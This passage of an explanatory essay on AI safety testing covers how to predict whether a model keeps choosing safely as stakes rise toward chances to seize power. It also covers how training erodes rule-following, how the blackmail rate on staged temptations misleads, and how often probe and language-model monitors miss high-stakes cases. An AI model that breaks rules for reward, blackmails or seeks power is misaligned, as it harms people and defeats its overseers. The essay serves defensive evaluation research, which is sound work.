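They also suggest that evaluators raise the value of completing the task, while holding the rule and the possible harm fixed, and see whether violations increase. An increase is a clear warning, but a flat violation rate within the training range is much weaker evidence that the disposition will hold, since the two networks with perfect records also had one.

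### Testing in steps

Forethought recommends training on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. In the worked example, the line against powers of ten predicts 88 percent safe choices at $100,000 and saturation predicts 95 percent, so the test would help choose between them. The highest tier is informative only if developers don't test on it until the end. If they check it after every change and keep the changes that raise the score, they are effectively training on it.

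Fitting several curves is better than choosing one because it shows how much of a forecast comes from the data. After each tier, developers can discard the curves that don't fit the results and report the range that the rest predict. For a decision about safety, the worst remaining curve matters more than the average. If the model still chooses safely 95 percent of the time at $1 million, that result rules out both straight lines, but not a curve that stays at 95 percent up to $10 million and then falls to 2 percent. Each new tier can rule out some curves, but others that fit all the results will always change just beyond it.

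Another method predicts a model's behavior from that of other models. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly fine-tuned models show a behavior in their training domain and in another domain. It converts each rate to a probit (its position on the standard bell curve) and finds that the models fall along a straight line when the two domains are plotted against each other. A rate of 50 percent has a probit of 0, 84 percent about 1, and 98 percent about 2. If probits are one unit lower in the second domain, a model that behaves well 98 percent of the time in the first should do so about 84 percent of the time in the second. These lines held across model families and settings for full-model fine-tuning, and earlier work found similar lines for the accuracy of image classifiers.

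This could save a lot of testing, since a developer could predict a new model's behavior in the second domain from its behavior in the first. One could try the same with stakes by plotting many models' rates at $1,000 against their rates at $1 million. But finding the line requires measuring some models in the second domain, and no such measurements exist for real opportunities to seize power. Forethought itself describes "a huge gulf" between gambles over $100,000 and a real chance at world domination.

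A forecast also applies only to the model that the developers tested. In Brennan and colleagues' analysis, an agent that learns by counting has met a situation 1,000 times and been rewarded each time for following a rule. Further training then rewards only finishing the task. The agent breaks the rule half the time after about 1,000 new examples, but a first violation is more likely than not after 37. With 100 copies running at once, that number falls to about four. The networks trained only on the newest example lost their good conduct far faster than those that kept training on their full history. Developers who continue to train a model therefore need to repeat the tests, and should probably keep the old safety examples in the training data.

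### Preparing for cases that no test can reach

Broader training data can turn some extrapolation into interpolation. Forethought suggests varying the kind of resource, the size of the prizes, the number of options, the agent's initial wealth and the background story, and sometimes having the AI estimate the odds itself. The theorem on ReLU networks implies that combinations of these features matter too, so some of the realistic tasks should involve large sums.

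Broader training leaves fewer independent tests, because developers can no longer use a kind of situation as an independent test once they add it to training. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate after training on staged temptations shows how misleading results on such situations can be. Forethought advises holding some of the variety back for testing.

Developers can also try to make the model's default response cautious. In another of their Llama 2 experiments, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on familiarity. To get this effect, developers therefore have to attach the cautious answers to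 unfamiliar examples.

Rewards can also affect how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed at random when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

It is uncertain how far this extends beyond questions of fact. In their earlier study of image networks, Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when, or how far, one can rely on reversion, and they leave multi-step decisions to future work. Abstaining is also not always safe. A model halfway through shutting down a chemical plant may do more harm by stopping than by continuing.

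For a few actions, a fixed prohibition may be better than a learned default. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent can start with the equivalent of 10,000 examples of people rejecting an action and one of people approving it. In a situation it has never met, it takes the action about once in 10,000 times, compared with half the time for an agent that starts with no preference. A true prohibition brings the rate to zero whatever the stakes, so no extrapolation is needed.

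Both approaches make a designer's mistake hard or impossible for the agent to correct. If people in fact approve of the action 5 percent of the time, the agent with the strong starting assumption will still take it less than half a percent of the time after 1,000 examples, and an agent with a prohibition will never learn to take it. A prohibition in this sense must also be enforced outside the model, such as by software that lacks permission to transfer money, because a language model may fail to follow a written instruction.

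Finally, developers can monitor a running model for high-stakes cases and pass those to a person or a more careful system. McKenzie and colleagues' probes use about a millionth of the compute needed to monitor with a separate language model. But with the threshold set to flag only 1 percent of ordinary texts, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55 percent.

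If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 430 in a million conversations, miss 570, and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and having a more compute-intensive monitor check the uncertain cases. The combination outperformed either method alone. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used also noticeably improved the probe.

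### What can a clean record show?

If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
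| 100 | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

With a bound of 0.3 percent, a model that makes a million such choices a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. No finite number of trials can show that the failure rate is zero.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who writes 200 questions and words each one in 50 ways collects 10,000 answers. If the model's failures depend on the question and not on the wording, there are only 200 independent trials, and the bound is 1.5 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

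The bound applies only to the stakes tested, and a clean record is weak evidence about the trend. Suppose a model's true failure rate is one in a million at $10 and one in a thousand at $1,000. In 1,000 trials at each amount, it has a better than one in three chance of a perfect record. But its log-odds of choosing safely fall by about 3.5 with every tenfold increase in the stakes. If that continues, it will choose safely only half the time at $100,000 and about 3 percent of the time at $1 million. To estimate the slope, a tester has to raise the stakes until some failures appear, while staying within the range where a failure would be harmless.
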